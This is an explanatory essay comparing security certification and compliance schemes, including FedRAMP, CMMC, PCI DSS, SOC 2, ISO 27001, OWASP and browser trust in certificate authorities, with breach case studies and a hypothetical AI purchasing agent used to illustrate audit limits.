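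On the traditional route, the provider documents how it meets a long list of NIST controls, pays an accredited assessor to check them, and finds an agency willing to sponsor it. The sponsor accepts the risk, FedRAMP reviews the package, and other agencies can then reuse the result. After that, the provider submits vulnerability scans every month, reports on the flaws it hasn't fixed, and pays for a new assessment every year. This continuous monitoring catches much more than a certificate that nobody revisits for three years, but it also produces many documents that someone has to read.

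In March 2025 FedRAMP began a reform called 20x, which tries to replace much of the written documentation with automated evidence. It uses "key security indicators", short statements of what should be true of the service. A requirement might be, for example, that only named administrators can edit the purchasing agent's list of permitted vendors. Traditionally the provider would describe its procedure and the assessor would check a sample of accounts. Under 20x, the provider would run a program that repeatedly checks the live system and records the results in a machine-readable form. The provider can then share this evidence directly with agencies through what FedRAMP calls a trust centre.

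The assessor's job is now to examine the checks themselves, because a check that tests the wrong setting will report success every day.

By July 2025, FedRAMP had granted 114 authorisations for the fiscal year, more than double the total for the whole of the previous year, according to GSA (2025), the agency that houses it. Only four services had come through the 20x pilot by then, so little of the increase came from 20x, but the traditional route had sped up. In September 2025 FedRAMP reported that it had eliminated the old backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days. Providers had also submitted 69 packages through the traditional route by late July, already more than in any earlier full year (FedRAMP, 2025). GovWhitePapers reports that the program lost 50 employees and about half its budget during this time.

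The pilot ran from April to September 2025. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP News 2026* counts 26 complete submissions and 13 authorisations under 20x by the end of that fiscal year. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes submissions ranging from "extremely high quality implementations to those that are terribly confusing". Providers had to involve their engineers heavily, so the work had partly moved from writers to programmers. The pilot required no agency sponsor, which attracted companies that had struggled to find one. The largest group of submissions came from makers of compliance software. These companies produce compliance evidence for a living, so their success is weak evidence that an ordinary cloud provider could do the same.

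A second pilot tested the method on services that handle moderately sensitive data. It was open only to providers that had passed the first pilot, priority AI products and a few kinds of compliance tool. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions and granted the first authorisations on March 6, 2026. It has since made 20x permanent. It scheduled the final rules for June 2026 and the first regular submissions for July to September, in three classes, the highest of which covers moderately sensitive data. Knox Systems, which sells services to companies seeking authorisation, describes this route as live.

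The results published so far give the number of authorisations and how many weeks they took. They can't show whether agencies using 20x services suffer fewer breaches, and finding out would take several years of incident data.

### Why the Pentagon stopped trusting contractors' own scores

Defence contractors keep sensitive but unclassified government information, such as drawings and specifications. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold it to meet 110 security requirements, which NIST publishes as Special Publication 800-171, but it mostly accepted their assurances without checking. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were not consistently implementing the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Congress asked for a consistent framework, and in 2020 the Pentagon set up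 the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors were meeting the requirements already in their contracts.

The design has three levels. At the first, a contractor that handles only routine contract information assesses itself every year against 15 basic requirements. The second level covers all 110 requirements, and the more sensitive contracts at that level would need an outside assessment every three years. The third level adds 24 requirements, and government staff do the assessment. At every level, the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies. A contractor without the level named in a solicitation cannot win the contract.

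The first phase began on November 10, 2025, and relied on self-assessment. Outside assessments were to become a general requirement a year later, but assessors were scarce. By December 2025 the scheme's accreditation body had authorised 92 firms, and 633 people had qualified as certified assessors. The head of CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, is quoted in SecurityWeek as saying that 80,000 contractors needed the second level and 270 had final certificates. To assess 80,000 contractors every three years, each of the 92 firms would have to finish more than one assessment every working day. PreVeil, another vendor, puts the total at about 1,600 certificates by June 2026. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors, and that relying on waivers could undermine the program.

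On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department, now calling itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" that it says were forcing innovative companies out of defence work. The department had earlier estimated the price of an assessment at between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration estimated costs of up to about $593,800 per small firm, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The higher figure probably includes preparation, much of which contractors had already been required to do since 2016.

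*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors conducted for CyberSheath. Fifty-three per cent called their compliance budgets "just right", 24 per cent said they had more than enough, and 90 per cent wanted legally required minimum standards. This suggests that cost was not the main obstacle for many contractors who stayed in defence work. It doesn't refute the Pentagon's argument, because CyberSheath benefits from such rules and the survey could not reach companies that had already left.

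The economics of CMMC were always harder than those of the other two schemes. One FIPS certificate can serve every product that contains the module, and one FedRAMP authorisation can serve every agency that rents the service, but a CMMC certificate covers only one contractor's systems. Roughly three-quarters of defence contractors are small businesses, with few sales to spread the cost over. The Pentagon also depended on the companies it was threatening to exclude, so excluding them would have hurt its own supply of parts.

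### Self-assessment under the False Claims Act

In late 2026 CMMC is still paused in its first phase. The Department of War may require only self-assessments at the first two levels, though it also carries out some assessments itself. Crowell & Moring's *Department of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) reports that contracting officers must also remove outside-assessment requirements from existing contracts. Contractors that hurried to get certified now have no formal advantage over those that waited. DefenseScoop reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told reporters the money these contractors spent was not "spent in vain", but some of them will presumably wait longer to get certified next time.

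The main deterrent to false self-assessments is the False Claims Act, a Civil War statute against defrauding the government. It lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and lets insiders sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money. A contractor that reports an inflated security score and then bills for its work may be liable. Morgan Lewis' *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements but Cybersecurity Obligations Remain* (2026) warns that the suspension does not remove this risk.

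In March 2025 the Justice Department announced a $4.6 million settlement with MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor that had reported a score of 104 out of 110. A consultant later told the company that its real score was minus 142. Contractors lose more points for some unmet requirements than for others, so a total can fall well below zero. The company corrected its score only after the government subpoenaed it. Pacific CMMC Intelligence's *The November 2026 Deadline Is Real* (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, puts total cybersecurity settlements under the Act at $52 million for the last fiscal year.

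Under the Act, "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a contractor that signs despite suspecting its score is wrong takes a much greater risk than one that makes an honest mistake. Many contractors seem to have such suspicions. In the CyberSheath survey, the average score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their score fell from 89 to 65 per cent. The survey took place in May 2026, when contractors still expected outside assessors that November. Perhaps the prospect of an audit made them check their answers more carefully, which would be an argument for keeping the audits.

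The Act is a poor substitute for an assessor in one respect, because it usually depends on an insider who knows about the false score and is willing to report it. However, it also covers what the company knew and signed in the years between assessments, which an assessor misses.

The Pentagon has not decided what comes next. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses and that Davies said over half supported the pause. She wants to replace point-in-time assessments with something continuous. She also complained that CMMC protects data but not the machinery on a manufacturer's production line. Contractors raised a more basic problem with scope. They can't always tell which files the rules cover because the government labels sensitive information so inconsistently. *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen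 it* (2026), by Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues against loosening the standard now. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in late October.

### A voluntary label for connected devices

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for consumer wireless devices, such as cameras and baby monitors, that meet a security standard. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the program in 2024. Manufacturers can sell devices without the label, so it gives them a reason to meet the standard only if shoppers look for it.

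Shoppers have had little chance to do so. The FCC chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead the program, then paused it in June 2025 over the company's ties to China (Neenan, 2026). According to the FCC, CTIA Certification, another company due to administer the label, withdrew that August. UL Solutions stepped down in December. The FCC named the ioXt Alliance as the new leader in April 2026 (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026).

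In November 2026 the FCC was still asking the public how the Cyber Trust Mark label should look and where it should go on the product. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) lists other open questions, including how manufacturers would renew a certification, how anyone would check products already on sale, and what to do when a program administrator withdraws.

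## Security standards enforced by private contracts

A shop that takes payment cards must accept the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in the same contract that lets it take cards, whereas manufacturers can sell cameras without the Cyber Trust Mark. Card companies, not a legislature, wrote PCI DSS, although some laws have since cited it. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa merged their separate security rules into one standard, and in 2006 they set up a council to maintain it.

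SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are also enforced through contracts, but through thousands of separate ones between companies and their customers. A company that fails to satisfy one customer can still sell to another.

### From the card network to the shop

A card network such as Visa usually contracts with banks, not with merchants (the businesses that accept its cards). The issuing bank gives a shopper a card, and the acquiring bank, or acquirer, signs up the merchant and collects its card payments. The network's rules bind the acquirer, which passes them on in its own contract with the merchant.

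Suppose a chain of garden centres cannot show that it complies. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* explains that Visa may fine the acquirer, which has to pay and must not claim that Visa fined the merchant. The acquirer's contract normally lets it recover the money from the chain. If the chain still does nothing, the acquirer can close the chain's account. Mastercard keeps a database of merchants that acquirers have dropped, and other acquirers check it before they take on a new customer.

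The standard applies to every system that stores, processes or transmits card data. It has 12 main requirements and more than 220 detailed ones, which cover matters such as encryption, software updates, logs and regular testing. How closely anyone checks them depends on how many card payments the merchant takes. Mastercard set out these levels in its rules of February 2025:

| Level | Mastercard and Maestro payments a year | Yearly check | Result goes to Mastercard |
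|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Full assessment by an approved outside assessor or a certified employee | Yes |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Self-assessment questionnaire, in many cases with an assessor's help | Yes |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million, counting online payments only | Self-assessment questionnaire | No |
| 4 | All other merchants | Self-assessment questionnaire | No |

A merchant moves up if it meets Visa's criteria for a higher level, and Mastercard can put any merchant in Level 1 if it thinks the risk justifies it. Even a Level 1 check may be less independent than it sounds, because one of the merchant's own executives can sign the final attestation unless a law forbids it, according to Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI*. At the lowest level, a small shop has to comply with the whole standard, but its acquirer only has to show Mastercard that it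 has a program for managing the risk from small merchants.

Merchants can also earn an exemption from the yearly check. They qualify under Mastercard's rules if, for example, at least 75 per cent of their payments go through terminals that read chip cards, they keep none of the most sensitive card data, and they have had no breach for three years. Exempt merchants must still comply with PCI DSS. The exemption encourages merchants to buy equipment that makes stolen data less useful, which may well improve security more than filling in another questionnaire.

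### How Visa got large merchants to comply

In March 2006 only about 12 per cent of the largest American merchants had shown that they complied. Visa had been fining acquirers, but the totals were small. They were $3.4 million in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006, according to a Visa announcement carried by the trade news site insideARM.

That December Visa offered acquirers up to $20 million in rewards for merchants that validated their compliance by the end of the following August. It set deadlines for late 2007, with fines of $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large or medium-sized merchant that missed them. From October 2007, acquirers would get certain lower transaction fees only for compliant merchants. Visa reported in a second announcement on insideARM that 77 per cent of the largest merchants had validated by the end of 2007, and that the share among medium-sized merchants had risen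 from 15 to 62 per cent in a year.

Fines alone can't explain why merchants complied. At $25,000 a month, a large merchant's acquirer would have paid $300,000 a year. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the record of a March 2009 hearing, puts the cost of compliance as high as $18 million a year for the largest merchants. Some of them could have saved money by paying the fines, but they would also have lost the lower fees and risked losing the ability to take card payments. Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft chain Michaels, told the committee that a retailer like his could not survive without taking Visa.

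Mastercard's current fines are also modest for a big company. The maximum fine for violations by a Level 1 or 2 merchant rises from $25,000 for the first in a calendar year to $200,000 for the fourth, or $375,000 for all four. The same rules allow Mastercard to have a merchant terminated or to expel the acquirer.

The card networks have seldom publicly cut a company off. In 2005 Visa and American Express announced that they would do so to CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor whose breach had exposed about 40 million card numbers. No public count exists of merchants that have lost card acceptance for failing PCI DSS. A network that excludes a large retailer loses its fees on every card sale there, so the threat of exclusion is probably more credible against a small shop, which the network hardly checks.

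### Heartland and the missing violation

Heartland Payment Systems was the sixth-largest payment processor in the United States. An assessor found it compliant in April 2008. On January 20, 2009, Heartland announced that intruders had broken into its systems. The breach eventually involved about 130 million card records.

Visa took Heartland off its public list of compliant service providers, but the trade journal Electronic Payments International reported that Visa let the company keep processing payments under strict conditions. Visa also chose not to penalise merchants that kept using Heartland. According to Dissent's *Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa's List* (2009), Heartland passed a new assessment and was due back on the list on May 4. The larger penalty was the settlement that the two companies announced in Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement*, under which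 Heartland would pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued the affected Visa cards.

Both Visa and the PCI council maintained that the standard had not failed. Robert Russo, the council's general manager, told the committee that no breached organisation had ever been found fully compliant at the time of its breach. He compared an assessment to a single frame of a film and said a company has to be compliant in every frame. A company can pass in April, then delay a software update or stop reading its logs, and be out of compliance by May. Russo's written answers cite a Verizon study of breaches, which found that 95 per cent of the victims lacked effective monitoring of access to their networks.

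Yvette Clarke, who chaired the hearing, thought the standard itself was inadequate. Her main example was Hannaford, a grocery chain. Hannaford learned on February 27, 2008, that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network, and it received its PCI certification the next day, while the intrusion was still in progress. Russo's comparison of an assessment to one frame of a film doesn't help much here, because the intruder was already in the network when the assessment took place.

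Jones criticised PCI DSS for allowing card numbers to cross a private network unencrypted. Michaels encrypted them anyway, but had to decrypt them before sending them to its bank, which would not accept encrypted payments. Jones said he had been asking for a change for three years, and that the thieves at Heartland had reportedly exploited this weakness. If so, a company could have met the encryption requirement and still lost the data. Russo replied that merchants had told the council that encryption inside their networks would be too expensive, and that none of the 350 organisations that commented on the standard in 2007 had asked for end-to-end encryption.

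The committee then asked exactly which requirements Heartland had broken, and Russo answered in general terms. Visa said it had received the information under a confidentiality agreement and suggested that the committee ask Heartland. So the public had to take it on trust that the company had lapsed.

There are good reasons to be careful with such findings. An investigator who arrives after a breach knows that something went wrong and can search more than 220 requirements for a failure. Some requirements, such as monitoring for intruders, will almost always look unmet when an intruder has gone unnoticed. The finding also affects who pays, since Visa may waive its charges if the investigator finds no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach. Another report in Electronic Payments International suggested that Visa had delisted Heartland and a second breached processor, RBS WorldPay,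 partly to protect itself in future lawsuits.

Companies often do let their controls slip, and Russo's claim could be true of every breach he had in mind. But a breach can hardly count as evidence against the standard if any gap found is treated as the company's failure.

### Target's unread alarms

Four years later the retailer Target had a similar dispute, which is much better documented publicly. Target told the Senate that its assessor, Trustwave, had certified it as compliant on September 20, 2013. Intruders entered its network on November 12, less than eight weeks later.

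The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* (2015) describes how thieves broke into Target's network in 2013 using the login details of a vendor, reportedly a heating and air-conditioning contractor. They spread malicious software to nearly all of Target's tills, and the software copied card data before the tills encrypted it. Target's security systems detected the intrusion, but its staff took no action until the Justice Department contacted the company on December 12. By then the thieves had data from about 40 million cards. Target had reported $248 million in costs by early 2015.

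Target expected investigators to find it non-compliant despite the September certificate, since they nearly always reach that conclusion after a breach.

Both explanations partly fit this case. The thieves took the data while it was unencrypted, so encrypting it once it was stored, as the standard required, could not have stopped them. But Target also ignored working alarms, which looks like the more important failure. An assessor can confirm in September that a company has an alarm system and a response procedure, but would have to set off an alarm without warning to learn whether anyone will respond in November. The purchasing agent's log poses the same problem, because an assessor could find it complete and accurate even if nobody at the company ever reads it.

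### Compliance in the middle of the year

Verizon, which sells PCI assessments and advice, has collected figures on how many organisations are compliant when checked between annual assessments. In its 2015 report, 80 per cent failed, according to Digital Transactions, a payments industry magazine. Security Management's *Payment Problems* puts full compliance at 55.4 per cent in 2016, the peak, and 27.9 per cent in 2019.

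These numbers differ from Visa's claim that about 90 per cent of large American merchants had validated their compliance by 2009, partly because the years and samples differ. Visa also counted companies that had passed the annual assessment, for which they could prepare, while Verizon checked whether companies still complied months later. The annual result is the one the card networks require.

Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) covers version 3.2.1 of the standard, which was in force from 2019 until March 2024. Fewer than half of the organisations kept up a program that could quickly find and fix missing controls. Regular security testing was the hardest requirement for them to sustain. Verizon's clients aren't a random sample, and Verizon benefits if companies think they need help, but its figures support the council's view that compliance fades after an assessment. The certificate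 is therefore less useful to anyone relying on it between annual assessments.

Verizon also reported that none of the breached organisations it had investigated were fully compliant at the time, as Information Security Buzz noted in 2017. But nearly half of the organisations in the same report had failed their mid-year check without any breach, which makes the finding less decisive.

The current version of PCI DSS puts more weight on whether a control achieves its purpose. Its last new requirements became mandatory on March 31, 2025. One requires online shops to keep track of the scripts running on their payment pages, because thieves had started to copy card details as customers typed them. In 2024, Verizon thought it was too early to judge whether the new version would help companies stay compliant for longer.

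### SOC 2 and the purchasing questionnaire

Before signing a contract with a software company, a large customer often sends it a long security questionnaire, even if the company never handles card data. Many customers accept a SOC 2 report in place of some of the answers, and others insist on one. A young company typically gets its first report because an important sale depends on it.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, which are broad. One, for instance, calls for the company to restrict access to its information so that it meets its own objectives. The company chooses the controls for doing this, and it also chooses and pays the accounting firm that gives the opinion.

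The supplier of the purchasing agent might state that a manager approves every change to a customer's list of permitted vendors. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether this control exists and is suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether it worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. If the supplier made 200 changes in that time, the auditor might examine 25 of them and find one that no manager had approved. The report would list this as an exception, but the auditor could still give a clean opinion after deciding that the problem was not serious enough to matter overall.

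SOC 2 has no certificate and no simple pass mark, although suppliers like to call themselves "SOC 2 certified". A customer should read the report for exceptions noted by the auditor, services it leaves out, and controls that customers are supposed to operate themselves, but a busy purchasing officer may only check that the report exists.

The supplier also chooses whether a SOC 2 report covers anything beyond security, which is mandatory. The optional categories are availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Processing integrity covers whether the system processes things completely, accurately and with proper authorisation, which is much closer to what a customer would want to know about a spending limit. Even if the supplier includes it, the auditor tests the controls that the supplier described and has no general duty to attack the agent or try to get forbidden orders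 past it.

### ISO 27001 and the choice of scope

An accredited body issues an ISO 27001 certificate for three years and checks it with a smaller audit each year. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not its products.

The organisation first defines the scope, which could be the whole company, one office or a single service. It then assesses its risks and chooses controls to reduce them. The 2022 edition of the standard, to which certified organisations had to move by October 31, 2025, lists 93 possible controls in an annex. The organisation records which of these it uses, and justifies leaving out the others, in a document called a statement of applicability. Auditors first review the documents, then visit or interview staff and look for evidence that the organisation does what it has written down.

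This flexibility is sensible for a standard that has to suit both a hospital and a three-person software company, but it also means that two certificates can have very little in common. The supplier of the purchasing agent might certify only the office that runs its customer support, and that scope would appear on the certificate in a line that few customers read. Or it might include the agent, identify overspending as a risk, and decide that the existing limit is good enough. The auditor would check whether the supplier had assessed that risk by its own method and whether the right manager had accepted it, but nobody would have to test the limit with trial orders.

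### Who could turn a company away

| Scheme | Who can refuse the company | Who can fine it | Who can exclude it from the market | Public record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | The acquirer | The network, through the acquirer | The network, or acquirers acting on its rules | Visa's fines of $4.6 million in 2006; Heartland delisted but still operating |
| SOC 2 | Each customer | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it | Nobody | None, because the reports are confidential |
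| ISO 27001 | Each customer, or the certification body | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it | Nobody | No overall count of refusals or withdrawn certificates |

An auditor can give a bad opinion under SOC 2, and a certification body can suspend or withdraw an ISO 27001 certificate, but neither can stop the company from trading. The main pressure on the company comes from lost sales, because a customer that dislikes a SOC 2 report can buy from someone else. Nobody counts those lost sales. Tens of thousands of organisations hold ISO 27001 certificates, so customers clearly have some influence, but they mostly use it to demand a report or certificate. A customer that wants a specific control tested, or a wider scope, has to negotiate for it, and a small customer of a large supplier is unlikely to succeed.

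Bargaining power matters under PCI DSS too. Jones complained in 2009 that the banks imposing the standard on retailers did not have to meet all of it themselves. Visa replied that PCI DSS applied to banks as well, and that an outside assessor checked Visa's compliance every year. Mastercard's 2025 rules let issuing and acquiring banks follow ISO 27001 instead of PCI DSS, and do not require them to prove that they comply with either.

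## Security standards written by open communities

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit community whose volunteers publish free advice on the security of web applications. Nobody has to follow the advice, and OWASP cannot penalize those who ignore it. Its best-known publication, the OWASP Top Ten, still reaches many software companies because customers and other standards bodies cite it in binding documents.

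A gatekeeper can also enforce openly discussed rules. The companies that vouch for the identity of websites have to satisfy a few browser makers. Since 2011, three well-known certifiers have left the business after browser makers stopped trusting them.

### The OWASP Top Ten

The OWASP Top Ten, first published in 2003, ranks the most serious kinds of weakness in web applications. According to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), OWASP originally meant it as a list of vulnerabilities for developers to fix immediately and for security staff to include in their reviews. The list was free and easy to refer to, so a customer who knew little about web security could ask a supplier for software without Top Ten flaws. Early versions of PCI DSS required merchants to follow OWASP's guidance when writing web applications, so card networks could fine merchants for not following a volunteer project's guidance.

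The list also spread through training. In *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025), Gisela Hinojosa, a consultant at the testing company Cobalt Labs, calls it "the standard we use to train pentesters", the people companies pay to attack their systems. Other frameworks refer to it too. In March 2026 the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue that helps companies follow several standards at once, published a mapping of the 2025 list to its own controls. OWASP also publishes a similar list for AI agents.

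Citation spread the list much further than OWASP could have done alone, but it also led people to use the list as a test, which it does badly. NVISO, a software testing company, points out that half of the ten categories now cover more than 30 entries each in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Suppose a company asks for a Top Ten test of the web page where its purchasing department edits the agent's list of permitted vendors. For the first category, broken access control, one tester might only check that the page requires a login, while another spends two days trying the page from every type of staff account, and both can truthfully report that they tested for it.

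OWASP now describes its Top Ten list as mainly an awareness document and rates it a "bare minimum" for penetration testing and code review. For both, it recommends its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) instead.

ASVS consists of individual requirements that a tester can check. OWASP's *ASVS requirements* dates the earliest versions to 2008 and counts 286 requirements in version 4.0.3, divided into levels so that a simple website does not need the same scrutiny as a bank. One requirement is that an application enforce its access rules on the server, where users cannot change them. For the vendor list, a tester would submit a change as an employee without permission and see whether the server refuses it. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* dates version 5.0.0 to May 2025 and describes the standard as filling a gap left by management standards such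 as ISO 27001.

OWASP does not certify anyone against ASVS, so this standard also depends on other organisations to enforce it. NCC Group's *Improving your application security with the OWASP ASVS* describes one of them, the App Defense Alliance, which Google helped found and which based its cloud application assessment on ASVS. Google requires this assessment from some developers whose servers handle Gmail users' data, and developers that refuse lose access to the data. However, a low-risk application can pass with a self-assessment or an automated scan, so the assessment may be much shallower than ASVS itself.

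There is little evidence on whether the listed flaws have become rarer. *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* reports one expert's view that "insecure design" dropped in the 2025 ranking because companies had improved. But a category also drops when others get worse, and OWASP keeps changing the categories. The latest edition merges some older ones and adds two (Underhill, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*). Injection flaws, in which an application runs an outsider's text as a command, fell from first place in 2017 to fifth in 2025. That is consistent with a real decline, but programming tools that handle such text safely by default could have caused it, rather than the list. Broken access control was on the first list in 2003 and ranks first on the latest one.

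### How browsers choose certificate authorities

When someone opens a bank's website, the site sends the browser a web certificate, a small file that links the site's domain name to an encryption key. Unlike the certificates in earlier sections, this one is not an assessment of the bank's security. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The browser accepts the signature if the authority is on a list of trusted authorities kept by the maker of the browser or operating system. Any authority on the list can normally sign for any website, so a break-in at a small Dutch authority can endanger Google's users.

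The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes the Baseline Requirements. They set out how an authority checks applicants, how long a web certificate may last, and how quickly the authority must revoke (cancel) a faulty one, usually within 24 hours or five days. Browser makers, above all Google, decide which authorities stay on the lists of trusted authorities, according to DigiCert, a large authority. The forum has no say in those decisions.

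An authority must be audited every year to stay on the list, and Mozilla (2020), which makes the Firefox browser, calls audits one of the main mechanisms it relies on. An authority that breaks a rule must also publish an incident report explaining what happened and how it will prevent a repeat. Anyone can read the report in Mozilla's public bug tracker and ask questions. If a browser maker loses confidence in the answers, it can remove the authority from its list. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla News*, counted 136 incidents open at some point between January 1 and May 20, 2024, including 25 for late revocation and six for audit delays or findings.

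This arrangement combines industry rules with public scrutiny. Companies write the requirements, and a few of those companies enforce them. Independent researchers, customers and rivals examine the evidence in public.

### DigiNotar in 2011

DigiNotar was a small Dutch company that issued web certificates. On November 1, 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that the company's system for issuing them met two European standards. The certification was valid for three years, with an audit every year.

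*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the attack and DigiNotar's response. An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on June 17, 2011, and issued the first fraudulent web certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed nine days later, when staff repaired a routine check that had stopped working. It revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find, hired a security firm and concluded by the end of July that it had contained the problem, but it did not tell Mozilla about the breach.

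DigiNotar had missed a fraudulent certificate for Google's websites. On August 28 a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from the Chrome browser on a Google support forum. Chrome had an extra check for Google's sites, so it rejected the certificate, which other browsers would have accepted. By then someone had been using the certificate for weeks to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, about 95 per cent of them in Iran. Investigators identified 531 fraudulent certificates, but they could not tell whether there were more, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled. Investigators would have the same problem with an AI agent that could edit its own log.

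Browser makers acted within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons for removing DigiNotar permanently: it had kept the breach secret, nobody knew how far the breach went, and attackers were using the certificates. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, at the government's request, but ended the exemption when the government withdrew its assurances. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20, just over three weeks after the Gmail user's post.

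By contrast, Mozilla had kept Comodo, another authority breached that year, on its list. Comodo had reported its fraudulent certificates immediately. Some readers of Mozilla's announcement thought Comodo was too big to remove, while others answered that punishing an honest report would teach authorities to hide future breaches.

The auditors' work looked poor in hindsight. SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge* lists problems on DigiNotar's servers including weak passwords, unpatched software and missing anti-virus protection. *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* (Frantzen, 2011) reports that the Dutch regulator found DigiNotar did not comply with one of the standards on its PricewaterhouseCoopers certificate. That finding came after the breach, so it has the same weakness as the card industry's findings about Heartland. A Mozilla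 manager answered "TBD" when Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting PricewaterhouseCoopers' audits.

### Certificate Transparency and Symantec

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency to let anyone see which web certificates an authority had issued, so that finding a bad one would no longer depend on a chance warning on one user's screen. The authority sends each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Browsers that enforce the system reject a certificate without enough timestamps. Each log also publishes a short mathematical fingerprint of its contents, and anyone who has saved an earlier fingerprint can check that the operator has not altered or deleted old entries. The owner of a domain can find a bad certificate if somebody checks the logs, but the system doesn't stop an authority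 from issuing one.

An early test came in 2015, when Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, including some for Google. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more certificates in the logs within minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google required Symantec to log every web certificate from June 2016, two years before Chrome required this of all authorities.

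On January 19, 2017, Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, posted a list of suspicious certificates he had found in the logs, many containing words such as "test". Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean partner that could issue web certificates in Symantec's name. Google's count of doubtful certificates grew to at least 30,000, a charge that Symantec disputed (Redmond Magazine, 2017). That is roughly the total number of certificates that Symantec's four partners had issued, and Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* confirms only the 127 as faulty. The dispute was mostly about whether anyone could trust the partners' other certificates.

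CrossCert's latest audit, by Ernst & Young's Korean office, found no problems. Symantec explained that CrossCert had issued the 127 certificates either years before the audit period or after it. The audit had also left out some of CrossCert's systems to save money, and the auditor's report did not mention this. Another audit had found poorly trained staff issuing certificates at a partner in Mexico. Symantec made the partner fix its procedures, but did not check the certificates the partner had already issued until the investigation in 2017. Symantec's own audit for 2015 reported that unauthorised employees could issue certificates, a problem the company finished correcting in June 2016. Mozilla received that report, raised no objection, and later decided that it could not fairly punish Symantec for those findings alone.

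Ending browser trust in Symantec's certificates took 21 months. Google first proposed starting in August 2017, but chose a slower plan because so many websites used Symantec. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would reject the older certificates in April 2018 and nearly all the others that October. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

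### Entrust in 2024

Entrust lost its place over a much less dangerous mistake. In March 2024 Ryan Dickson, of Google's Chrome team, told Entrust that about 26,668 of its certificates lacked a required link to its published policy. Entrust argued that the omission had no effect on security, kept issuing certificates without the link and proposed changing the rule. The rules gave it five days to revoke the faulty certificates. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* records that Entrust had revoked 55 per cent of them by May 1.

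Entrust had promised in 2020, after similar incidents, to revoke on time. Mozilla considered the new mistakes "relatively minor initially" but demanded a report on why so little had changed. Entrust delivered the report on June 7, and a reader noted in the public discussion that some of its commitments nearly repeated the old ones. On June 27, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and broken commitments. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) responded that Entrust was disappointed and committed to improving.

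The cut-off came in November 2024, about eight months after Dickson's alert. Apple and Mozilla set theirs for later that month. Certificates that Entrust had already issued kept working until they expired, so websites had time to change supplier. Audits played little part, and Mozilla's summary of the incidents does not credit an auditor with finding any of them.

### Let's Encrypt and shorter lifetimes

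Entrust blamed some of its late revocations on customers who could not replace their certificates quickly, for example because they froze system changes at the end of a quarter. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, had already shown that replacement could be automated. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, such as placing a particular file on the site. Completing the challenge shows that the program controls the domain, and the program then receives and installs the certificate. It later renews the certificate in the same way.

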